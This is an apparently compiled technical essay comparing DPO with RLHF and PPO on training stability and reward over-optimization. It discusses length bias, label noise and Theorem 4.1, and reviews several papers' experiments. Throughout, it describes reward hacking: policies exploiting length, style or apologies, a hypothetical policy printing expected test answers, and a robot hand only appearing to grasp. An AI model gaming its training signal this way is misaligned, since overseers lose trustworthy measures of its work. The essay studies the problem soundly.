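Judges can favor longer responses. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, ChatGPT won 61% of comparisons with a reference model when its prompt limited it to 1,000 characters. Without the limit it won 89%, though under a slightly different set of simulated judges.

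The labels are the best choice of proxy when comparing RLHF with DPO, because both methods start from them. The implicit reward is more useful for explaining a known failure. The definition matters less in practice, because researchers can vary the KL budget and measure quality independently without settling which proxy the policy exploited. Rafailov and colleagues did this, using GPT-4 to measure quality.

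### Overfitting, label noise and shared bias

A drop in quality during preference training can have more mundane causes, and the remedies differ.

Overfitting means that the model learns chance features of a finite sample. Gao and colleagues regard it as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on the sample and the goal is to do well on new cases too. The standard test is whether performance gets worse on fresh pairs from the same source, and the standard cure is more data from that source. In one of their checks, a reward model trained four times over on the same 2,000 comparisons had no better gold score than one trained on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

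Over-optimization can occur even when a model passes this test, because an optimized policy produces kinds of responses found in neither the training pairs nor the fresh ones. For example, a reward model may correctly learn that longer answers are better among answers of 50 to 150 words, but misjudge answers of 500 words.

Reward hacking and overfitting are hard to separate where data is scarce. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers a dataset with many comparisons for a good response and only one for a bad response. If the good response is better by one point of reward, the bad one still wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, DPO raises the bad response's probability because of one unlucky label. Rashidinejad and Tian call this reward hacking. It is also overfitting, since more labels for the bad response would correct it. However, the error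 would barely affect average loss on fresh pairs, because few of them would include the bad response.

Label noise is random error that favors no particular kind of response. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and a quarter of the labels then flip at random. A's share drops to about 62% and the estimated gap to 0.47. A still ranks above B, but learning this reliably takes more data.

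Noise in the proxy score has a similar effect. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the proxy is real on average. True quality is then lower than the proxy score but keeps rising with it. Gao and colleagues conclude that this simple kind of noise cannot be the only cause, because their gold scores fell. They mainly suspect proxy errors on responses unlike the training data. Their labels were free of random errors, so over-optimization does not require label noise.

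Label noise may still make Goodhart effects worse. In *AlpacaFarm*, optimizing harder eventually lowered win rates when the labels came from humans or from simulated annotators with added noise, but not when they came from a single, much more consistent GPT-4 prompt. The paper's explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a poorer reward model. But the same GPT-4 prompt also judged the results, so the test could not have revealed any flaw in GPT-4's preferences. Aouad and colleagues found that the relation between data and peak quality kept the same form when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

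A systematic bias that raters share is harder to detect. If every rater prefers confident answers whether or not they are correct, the labels are consistent, and collecting more of them only measures the bias more precisely. Testing on new pairs from the same raters won't reveal the bias, because those pairs share it. Gold-model experiments can't reveal it either, because they treat the labeler's verdict as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work and mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Gold-model experiments therefore cover only the part of the Goodhart problem that arises between the labels and the trained policy.

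### Stable or unstable, robust or exploitable

Since optimization stability and Goodhart robustness are separate properties, a run can have both, either one or neither.

- **Stable and robust.** In the programming experiments of Xu and colleagues, PPO with all three improvements raised the share of problems solved. The reward came from running test cases, which is close to the real goal, so there was little to exploit.
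- **Unstable and robust.** Basic PPO, with the same kind of reward, left the model worse than before training. The reward signal was just as sound, and the optimization failed.
- **Stable and exploitable.** The PPO runs of Gao and colleagues produced curves regular enough for a two-parameter formula, and the gold score still fell as the proxy score rose.
- **Unstable and exploitable.** *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Imagine basic PPO with noisy gradients trained against it. Some seeds would collapse into nonsense, and the others would produce a model that apologizes in every answer.

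The two programming examples separate the properties because they change only the optimizer and keep the type of reward fixed. Better optimization cannot fix a bad proxy. In the apology example, it would let the seeds that collapsed train successfully, giving the developer more models that apologize.

A failure can fit more than one category. The DPO run that left Xu and colleagues' code model unable to solve any test problem was clearly a collapse. It was also over-optimization, with the labels as the proxy, if the model's fit to the labels was still improving as its programs became nonsense.

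### A smooth run with longer answers

A harder case is a DPO run whose loss falls smoothly while the model's answers grow longer but no better. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern of length and quality in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue data. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, the model's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked. Over the rest of two passes, length and KL kept increasing, but the win rate did not improve.

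If the loss also falls smoothly and other seeds behave similarly, training is stable. The model's fit to the labels, taken here as the proxy, improves while quality stays flat. Whether the run is robust to Goodhart effects therefore depends on whether over-optimization requires quality to fall or only to stop improving.

When GPT-4 is the proxy, the early part of the run is more suspect than the later part. The win rate rose as the answers got longer, and GPT-4 is known to favor long answers, so some of the improvement may not have been real. The later plateau doesn't indicate that the policy was over-optimizing for GPT-4's judgments, because the win rate had stopped rising.

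A flat win rate can also hide a decline. Suppose extra length adds five points to the win rate and the total stays at 60%. The model would then win only 55% at equal length. This inference isn't certain, because the bonus for length may stop growing once answers are long enough. Comparing answers of similar length would help settle this.

Park and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the plateau was avoidable. When they added a length penalty to the loss, the win rate kept improving throughout training, so the data could support a better model than ordinary DPO produced. The ordinary run was therefore stable but exploitable, because the policy took a shortcut that the training signal allowed. Park and colleagues showed that this run missed a possible improvement, but they did not show that true quality fell.

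## What the 2023 DPO paper claimed and what its experiments showed

Most of the DPO paper's claims about stability concern optimization. In the abstract, Rafailov and colleagues follow the word "stable" with a list of burdensome parts of RLHF that DPO makes unnecessary: fitting a reward model, sampling from the language model during fine-tuning, and significant hyperparameter tuning. The preprint's current abstract omits the reward model item, which fit poorly with the subtitle's description of the language model as "secretly a reward model". It also says that DPO "matches or improves" response quality in summarization and dialogue, while the conference version says only "improves".

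The body of the paper uses "stable" and "robust" for other things too.

| Wording | What it describes | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF is "often unstable", DPO is "stable" | Training with and without reinforcement learning | Optimization stability |
| "almost no tuning of hyperparameters" | The effort needed to find good settings | Optimization stability |
| "fairly stable over the course of training" | The win rate of the dialogue model as training goes on | Mainly optimization stability, with some bearing on Goodhart robustness |
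| "much more robust to the sampling temperature" | Quality when the finished model writes more or less randomly | Neither |

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model generates text. At 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to its own probabilities. In the summarization experiment, PPO's win rate fell as low as the base model's at high temperatures, while DPO's fell much less. This result is useful to anyone deploying the model. But changing the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so it adds no optimization pressure, and a model that pads its answers could do so at every temperature.

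### The sentiment experiment

The best-controlled experiment used GPT-2-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters, to continue IMDb movie reviews, with the aim of making them positive. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a real review. An existing sentiment classifier estimated the probability that a text was positive, and Rafailov and colleagues treated its score as the true reward.

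"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" first fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts. This gave six pairs per prompt, or 150,000 in total. In each pair, the continuation that a sentiment classifier scored higher counted as preferred. The same classifier later scored the trained models' outputs.

The experiment compared DPO with three versions of PPO and two other baselines. One version of PPO learned a reward model from the pairs, as RLHF normally does. The other two, called PPO-GT for "ground truth", used the classifier's score directly. One of these used the default settings of a public software library. The team implemented the other itself, with normalized rewards, batches of 1,024 samples and further tuning, so PPO got more tuning than DPO did. The remaining baselines were fine-tuning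 on the preferred continuations alone and "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of preferred continuations and lowers that of rejected ones.

A method can usually get more reward by moving further from the reference policy, so a fair comparison has to account for KL divergence from that policy. The team made 22 training runs, using four values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and four KL targets from 3 to 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average true reward and KL divergence, then plotted one against the other. DPO gave the best trade-off by a wide margin, achieving more reward for a given KL than both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO-GT.

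DPO's lead over PPO-GT is the strongest result in the paper, and it cannot be a Goodhart effect. PPO-GT trained on the true reward, which the experiment also used to score policies, so there was no learned reward model whose errors it could exploit. PPO-GT must therefore have fallen short because of its optimization.

The DPO derivation implies that, for any KL budget, some policy of the form π* (the reference policy reweighted exponentially by the true reward) achieves the highest possible expected reward. No method, including DPO, can exceed it. PPO-GT earned less reward than DPO at the same KL, so it must have missed the optimum.

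A policy can have a higher KL divergence from the reference policy than it needs to achieve its expected reward. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Efficient | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
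| Wasteful | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Efficient, larger budget | 76% | 12% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The wasteful policy has moved probability from C to B, which gains nothing because both have the same reward. Noisy gradients can cause this kind of drift. The reward signal is perfect throughout, so a better reward model would not help.

DPO also had less information to train on. PPO-GT could get an exact score for every new continuation it generated, while DPO had only a fixed set of labels marking which of two continuations was better. A pair with scores of 0.99 and 0.02 got the same kind of label as a pair with scores of 0.61 and 0.60. DPO still did better, which makes it more likely that PPO-GT was training badly.

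This may not apply to PPO in general. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments after they improved its training. They tested dialogue and programming, not sentiment, so they didn't directly overturn the IMDb result. But their work suggests that much of the gap in 2023 came from weak PPO baselines.

### Could the sentiment experiment have revealed over-optimization?

The experiment could in principle have detected over-optimization, because it is in effect a gold-model experiment with the classifier as the gold model. If DPO's true reward had risen and then fallen as KL grew, that would have been over-optimization, with the labels as the proxy. Rafailov and colleagues report no such fall.

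The conditions were very favorable, though. The labels contained no random errors, and there were many of them for such a narrow task. The continuations in the pairs came from the reference policy, so the data represented its typical output well. The reward is a probability and can't exceed 1, so policies that already write positive reviews can differ only a little in reward. A method could easily be robust here and fail with a few thousand noisy human comparisons. Like any gold-model experiment, this one also could not detect a bias in the gold model.

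Comparing PPO trained on a learned reward model with the team's own version of PPO-GT would have been a more direct way to look for Goodhart effects in RLHF. The two differed mainly in the reward they trained on, so a gap between them at equal KL would give an estimate of the harm done by errors in the learned reward. The paper mainly discusses DPO's lead over both.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the same IMDb setup and classifier, and plots reward against KL for DPO runs at different values of β. The runs use only 175 selected comparisons, less than 1% of the number used in 2023. That would be a harder setting for DPO, although the paper's purpose is to find out which comparisons are most worth labeling.

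### Summarization and the shift to news

The summarization experiment used human preferences, so the labels could contain errors and biases. The data were the Reddit comparisons released with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and the models started from GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a temperature of 0, which was PPO's best temperature.

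Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries from the two methods, and the raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 judgments, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 64%, or somewhat wider because some pairs had more than one rater. DPO's lead is probably real for these two trained models, but it may well be small.

GPT-4's judgment of the same matchup depended on the wording of the prompt. When a simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. A second prompt added that a good summary is "both precise and concise" and leaves out irrelevant details, and DPO's share rose to 54%. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because, with the simple one, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The paper's clearest example of a flawed signal is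 this bias in the evaluation judge.

The summarization result has some bearing on flawed training signals because the labels came from people and the evaluation did not reuse them. But the experiment compares one DPO policy, trained with β at 0.5, with one PPO policy, so it does not vary the optimization pressure. The result of 61% against 57% would fit equally well if neither policy had over-optimized or if both had passed their peak and PPO had gone further past it.

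Individual outputs don't settle the question either. In one appendix example, PPO's summary of a post about a marriage proposal ends in a long row of periods. Either a badly tuned run or a reward model that mistakenly scores trailing periods highly could produce that.

The team then tested both summarizers on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the ones in the dataset 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence that DPO policies can generalize about as well as PPO policies, even though PPO had also trained on extra prompts without preference labels.

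This test is relevant to Goodhart effects because Gao and colleagues mainly suspected proxy errors on responses unlike the training data. However, over-optimization produces unfamiliar responses by pushing the policy away from where it began, and the news test changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles. A policy that had learned a bad habit from the labels, such as padding, could keep it on news articles and still beat a weaker competitor. The result is therefore only weak evidence of Goodhart robustness.

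### Dialogue without a PPO baseline

For dialogue, the researchers trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had released. For comparison, they tried a PPO model from a well-known source, but they couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were also struggling in May 2023 to get open replications of RLHF to work.

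The team compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead of PPO, using a learned reward model to pick the best response. They considered this a rough guide to what PPO could achieve, partly because both optimize the same reward. DPO performed about as well or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the dataset.

That result reflects well on DPO's performance, but it can't support the claim that DPO trains more stably than PPO. Best-of-128 doesn't update the policy, so it has no policy training run whose stability could be compared with DPO's.

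An appendix reports best-of-N sampling results for dialogue and summarization with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 responses. Performance leveled off after roughly 64 to 128. A larger N selects more strongly for the reward model's score, so this is a small test of Goodhart effects on human preference data. But the selection pressure was mild, because choosing the best of 128 gives a KL divergence of at most log 128 − 127/128, or about 3.9. Diminishing returns are enough to explain the plateau. The curve also concerns a separate reward model, so it isn't direct evidence about DPO.

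The closest thing to a Goodhart test of DPO on human data is a plot of its dialogue win rate during training, as judged by GPT-4. Rafailov and colleagues describe the improvement over the dataset's responses as "fairly stable over the course of training" at different sampling temperatures. GPT-4's judgments were separate from the training labels, so the plot would probably have revealed a steep fall in quality, and it shows none. But it doesn't show the policy's KL divergence from the reference model or include runs with smaller values of β. GPT-4 may also have favored longer responses, and the win rate dipped slightly toward the end.

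### Seeds, gradient noise and tuning

The direct case for stable optimization is also thinner than the abstract suggests. It consists of an argument that PPO's gradient is noisy and the fact that DPO worked with light tuning. The paper, including its appendices, reports no measurement of gradient noise and no repeated DPO runs that differ only in their seed. The sentiment experiment uses different seeds only for fine-tuning on preferred continuations, a baseline with no setting like β to vary. The comparison with PPO-GT supports the argument about noise only indirectly, because PPO can miss the optimum for other reasons.

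The evidence on tuning is better. By default, the team used a β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ with a 150-step warm-up. For summarization they changed only β, to 0.5, and they say they did not meaningfully tune it. Nearly the same settings worked for three models on three tasks, which is some evidence that DPO does not need careful tuning for each new problem.

Still, light tuning shows that this team found good settings easily, not that bad settings do little harm. The team already used a learning rate close to the low ones that Lambert recalls other groups taking months to find.

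The missing seeds matter most for small differences such as the four points in summarization. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports five seeds for DPO and its variants, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and grade-school math problems. DPO solved 49.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If summarization win rates varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and a four-point lead could easily be luck. This is only a rough guide, since the tasks are quite different. The same experiments also show that smooth training and good results are only loosely connected. In SPPO, one of the variants, the loss diverged to 84, yet the model solved 52.6% of the problems, slightly more than with ordinary DPO.

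Other recent evidence on seeds is more favorable to DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five sequences of training stages on three models with three seeds each, and found that DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. DPO's effect on a later stage of GRPO training depended on the model and the measure. The test measured how closely models reproduced a mixture of political views in their training data, so the findings may not carry over to summarization or dialogue.

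The 2023 appendices document one collapse, which came from unlikelihood training, not PPO. Unlikelihood training is in effect DPO without the weight on each pair. Given a post about a girlfriend who hadn't replied to messages, the summarization model trained this way wrote "girl" followed by "when" repeated dozens of times. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the meaningless text to minimizing the rejected response's probability without constraint, and they left the method out of the summarization and dialogue comparisons. The failure is evidence that DPO's weighting helps prevent collapse, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with reinforcement learning, because unlikelihood training doesn't use reinforcement learning either.

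### The question left open

In the limitations paragraph, Rafailov and colleagues ask how over-optimization appears in direct preference optimization, and whether the slight late decline in the dialogue win rate is an instance of it. They also call for a fuller study of how DPO generalizes compared with an explicit reward function, and note that their largest model had only six billion parameters.

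The researchers could not tell from their data what caused the decline. A small dip might come from chance variation in GPT-4's judgments or from overfitting to the finite set of pairs. The policy might also have moved toward worse responses that the labels did not cover. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeated runs, fresh preference pairs and a range of KL budgets. The researchers asked what form over-optimization takes in DPO, so they evidently did not think that removing the separate reward model had ruled it out. Rafailov and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, this time varying the KL budget across three model sizes.

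## Does removing the reward model remove reward hacking?

DPO does have a reward model, and a policy can hack a reward without exploiting a reward model's errors. The argument that DPO should be immune to reward hacking because it has no reward model to exploit is therefore unsound, though its logic is valid.

### The two premises

Reward hacking requires a flawed signal, but that signal need not come from a neural network. For example, a policy rewarded for passing software tests could learn to recognize the tests and print the expected answers. Preference labels are also a flawed signal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that researchers have found reward hacking in both RLHF and DPO, with policies exploiting shortcuts such as length and style.

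DPO's implicit reward comes from the same labels that would be used to train a reward model, so wrong labels and gaps in the data can distort either. A defender of the argument could reply that "reward hacking" should mean only the exploitation of a reward model, but the argument would then depend on DPO not having one.

DPO also gives developers less control over how far the policy exploits errors in the reward. In RLHF, a developer can stop PPO before the policy has fully exploited the reward model. DPO has no separate second stage to stop early, because a policy trained with DPO is by construction always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward at the β used in training. If the implicit reward overrates a response, the policy already produces that response too often.

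Immunity to reward errors would also conflict with the main theoretical argument for DPO, its equivalence to RLHF. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". If the best policy under that objective exploits an error in the fitted reward, a method that reaches the same policy without a separate reward model exploits the error too.

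### Theorem 4.1: DPO can find whatever PPO can find

Xu and colleagues compare two sets of policies for a given preference dataset. The PPO set contains every policy a developer could get by fitting a reward model as well as possible and then optimizing perfectly against it. The DPO set contains every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that the DPO set contains every policy in the PPO set, as well as others.

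The proof of the first half is short:

1. Take a reward model r with the lowest possible loss on the data.
2. The best policy for r under the RLHF objective is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x).
3. The implicit reward of that policy is r minus β log Z(x), so it differs from r only by a constant for each prompt.
4. The DPO loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss on r.
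5. No policy can do better, because every policy's implicit reward is itself a possible reward model, and r already has the lowest loss.

Suppose the reward model r wrongly gives a high score to a response that nobody compared, and PPO learns to produce it. The resulting policy is also one of DPO's optimal solutions, so DPO is not, in principle, immune to reward hacking. We can't tell from the theorem how often DPO training ends at such a policy, because the theorem only covers which policies are optimal.

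*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the equivalence behind the proof holds even when raters have different preferences, so DPO and RLHF still produce the same policy if they use the same β.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They are right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favors the rejected response. But the DPO derivation doesn't need their condition, because it concerns how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 1% and B 99%, raters prefer A 73% of the time, and β is 1. The optimal policy under both methods gives A about 2.7%. Both policies still favor B because the reference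 policy pulls them toward it. If every label favors A, DPO pushes the odds of A up without limit, but the reward model's loss does the same to the reward gap.

### Does DPO have extra solutions?

The second half of Theorem 4.1 rests on a counterexample with three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which response 1 beats response 2. If a policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, its DPO loss is

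$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though 90% of the time it gives a response that nobody rated. PPO can't produce this policy, because the optimal RLHF policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero.

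The counterexample depends on that zero. DPO's derivation assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability, and language models do, since their output layer assigns a positive probability to every token. If the reward model can also represent any reward function, the converse also holds. The implicit reward of any policy that minimizes the DPO loss also minimizes the reward model's loss, and that policy is the best one for that reward. The two sets therefore coincide, and DPO has no extra solutions.

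Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a similar result. RLHF and DPO have the same optima when the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the policy class contains the optimum. This holds regardless of how well the preference data cover the possible responses.

The counterexample still shows a difference between PPO and DPO on very unlikely responses. Suppose the third response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ instead of zero, and β is 0.1. For PPO to make it nine times as likely as response 1, the reward model would have to score it nearly 12 points higher. Such an error is possible in theory but would be very large. The DPO loss contains no term for the third response, so it does not discourage the same increase in probability.

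Xu and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses. Each prompt had a different best response, so the best responses formed the diagonal of an eight-by-eight grid. They generated a random preference dataset that covered only some of the pairs, then trained small neural networks with DPO and with PPO.

Both DPO and the learned reward model gave high values to some responses outside the data. In one highlighted case, DPO raised the probability of such a response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the flawed reward model but still kept the probability of the highlighted responses low and learned the optimal policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the explicit KL penalty.

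The reference probability is 0.11, so the zero in the counterexample can't explain this result. The two methods could have reached the same policies, but training led them to different ones. The test is evidence of a practical difference in one small setting, but it doesn't confirm that DPO has extra solutions.

### A worked example with three responses

DPO can go wrong even when the reference policy gives every response some probability, as a variation on the counterexample shows. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Raters compared only responses 1 and 2, and preferred response 1.

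| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Near | 0.8991 | 0.0009 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Far | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

The near policy moves probability from the rejected response (response 2) to the preferred one (response 1), as a developer would hope. The far policy gives the unrated response (response 3) 90% of the time. Both policies make response 1 999 times as likely as response 2, so the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × log 999 ≈ 0.69 for both. The loss is −log σ(0.69) ≈ 0.41 in both cases, regardless of how good response 3 is.

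If every label favors response 1, neither policy is quite optimal, because the loss keeps falling as response 2 becomes less likely. If response 1 won 66.6% of many comparisons, both policies would minimize the loss.

RLHF faces the same ambiguity one step earlier. Suppose a reward model gives response 1 a score of 0.69 and response 2 a score of 0. Its loss is also 0.41, whatever score it gives response 3. That unconstrained score determines what the best policy does:

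| Reward model's score for response 3 | Probability of response 3 under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (midway between the other two) | 0.7% |
| 0.62 | 10% (the near policy) |
| 1.06 | 90% (the far policy) |

An error of 0.44 points is enough to turn the near policy into the far one, so both methods can end up at the far policy. In RLHF this happens only if the reward model overrates response 3, whereas in DPO it can happen because the data don't determine the probability of response 3.

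### Proposition 1 and the tree experiment

Dividing the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 by nine and giving the remaining probability to response 3 turns the near policy into the far policy. Rafailov and colleagues generalized this construction in their 2024 paper on over-optimization. They represent the dataset as a matrix with one row per comparison and one column per possible prompt-response pair. Each row has +1 in the preferred response's column, −1 in the rejected response's column and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by the policy's log-ratios gives the differences that the loss depends on.

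The matrix has far more columns than rows, so many changes to the policy leave every difference unchanged. According to Proposition 1, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while putting weight on responses outside the data, provided two conditions hold. First, each prompt must have at least one response that the data don't contain, which is nearly always true. Second, some change to the log-probabilities of the compared responses must leave all the differences unchanged.

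Rafailov and colleagues call the second condition harder to satisfy and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. But lowering the log-probabilities of all compared responses to a prompt by the same amount always works, as in the example above. Conflicting labels matter instead because they give the DPO loss a minimum at finite reward differences. In the paper's example, response 1 beats response 2 once and loses to it once. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on a third response.

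They then tested whether training moves probability in this way. They built a tree in which a small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, with three options each time. This resembles a language model choosing tokens, but with only 27 possible sequences, the researchers could track the probability of each one. After training the network to imitate three sequences, they gave it a single preference between two of those and trained it with DPO and two other direct methods, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

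All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few. Changing β didn't alter the general pattern. The DPO results were very noisy, including in three repeat runs at a β of 0.1, and in some plots the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a sign that the loss has many solutions that differ in how much probability they put on unseen sequences.

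The experiment is only limited evidence of reward hacking. It has no defined true quality for its unseen sequences, so it shows that probability moves but not that the policy gets worse. It also has no RLHF run for comparison. Using a single preference is an extreme case, as the researchers acknowledge, although real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

### What still differs in practice

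Because the two methods can have the same optima, any practical difference between them must come from which optimum training reaches, or from limits on what the networks can represent and learn.

PPO calculates its KL penalty on responses that the policy generates, so the penalty rises when the policy moves to response 3. If the reward model gives response 3 a score of 0.62, the near policy scores 0.62 on the RLHF objective and the far policy scores 0.45. The KL penalty accounts for about two thirds of that difference. DPO calculates its log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so its loss has no penalty on responses the policy generates.

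DPO's best solutions can include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses outside the data, whatever the value of the coefficient β. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. The analysis assumes that the reference policy covers every response and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. A different β can still change how quickly training approaches such a policy.

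Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) reach a related result in *Explicit Preference Optimization* for datasets with one label per pair. The policies that minimize the DPO loss don't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. In practice, DPO models still resemble their reference, which Hu and colleagues attribute to early stopping and other limits on training. The protection that developers expect from β may therefore come largely from not training for too long.

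But an explicit penalty is only a partial defense. If the reward model scores response 3 at 1.06, the far policy still scores higher on the RLHF objective, 0.84 to 0.67, with the penalty included. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the penalty acted much like early stopping in their PPO runs.

**Sampling.** PPO also scores each response that the policy starts to produce, so if the reward model correctly gives response 3 a low score, PPO can push that response's probability back down. Xu and colleagues found signs that this matters on a safety dataset. They started from a Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned on a different dataset, Alpaca. DPO raised the model's share of safe responses from 41.6% to 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%.

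Much of DPO's difficulty came from the mismatch between the model's responses and those in the preference data. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference dataset before running DPO, 71.8% of its responses were safe. They then had that model generate new responses, labeled them with a learned reward model and ran DPO again. After two rounds of this, 99.7% of responses were safe, though they were still much less helpful than PPO's. This method uses a separate reward model again, so reward hacking is again possible.

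A reward model can correct the policy on new responses only if it scores them accurately. Swamy and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries by comparing offline and online DPO with the same preference data, starting model and loss. The offline version trained on the original pairs, while the online version generated 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. Across three seeds, GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries.

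This result is puzzling because the reward model was trained on the same pairs, and sampling can't add information about human preferences. Both versions used the same regularizer, so a difference in regularization can't explain it. Swamy and colleagues found that an explicit reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model is easier to learn than a policy.

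*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges that kind of explanation by showing that an implicit reward can learn to recognize correct answers without the policy learning to generate them. The researchers trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are much harder to find than to check. The implicit reward identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model, although the underlying policy couldn't generate a single correct route.

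"Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?" attributes the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on surface wording. An explicit reward model scores a response using the network's internal representation of it, which can be similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may lower that of a paraphrase. In tests with six language models, explicit reward models generally did better on paraphrased or translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

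*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), an earlier paper, found a more consistent disadvantage for the implicit reward. It trained both kinds of reward on one source of data and tested them on another. The implicit reward did worse both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when the responses came from different models.

Theory doesn't favor RLHF in every case. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods when either the policy or the reward model is too limited to represent the right answer. If the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO given unlimited data. But DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the reward model is too limited, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. The second case may matter in practice, since the largest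 InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion.

Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has an advantage over DPO when data is limited and the true reward depends on only a few features. In their construction, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of samples. A suitable reward-learning method can reduce the error to roughly (k log d)/n, where k is the number of features that matter. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, d is 1,000 and k log d is about 69. These figures leave out constants, so they show how the errors scale, not their actual ratio.

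### The best case for DPO: it does not search

A better argument for DPO's robustness is that it doesn't search for high-scoring responses during training. When PPO samples a response that the reward model overrates, it makes that response more likely. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in 10,000. A PPO run that samples 200,000 responses would sample about 20 of these overrated ones even if training didn't make them more likely. A DPO run on a fixed dataset generates no responses, so it has fewer chances to find errors in its training signal.

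Rafailov and colleagues take this argument seriously in an appendix to the 2024 paper. They note that over-optimization in RLHF is usually explained by two steps, learning a proxy reward from limited data and constantly querying that proxy about new responses. At first glance, neither applies to DPO.

Their reply views DPO one token at a time. In this analysis, each possible next token has a value Q, and the value of the text so far combines the values of all possible next tokens:

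$$V = \beta \log \sum_{\text{tokens}} \exp(Q/\beta)$$

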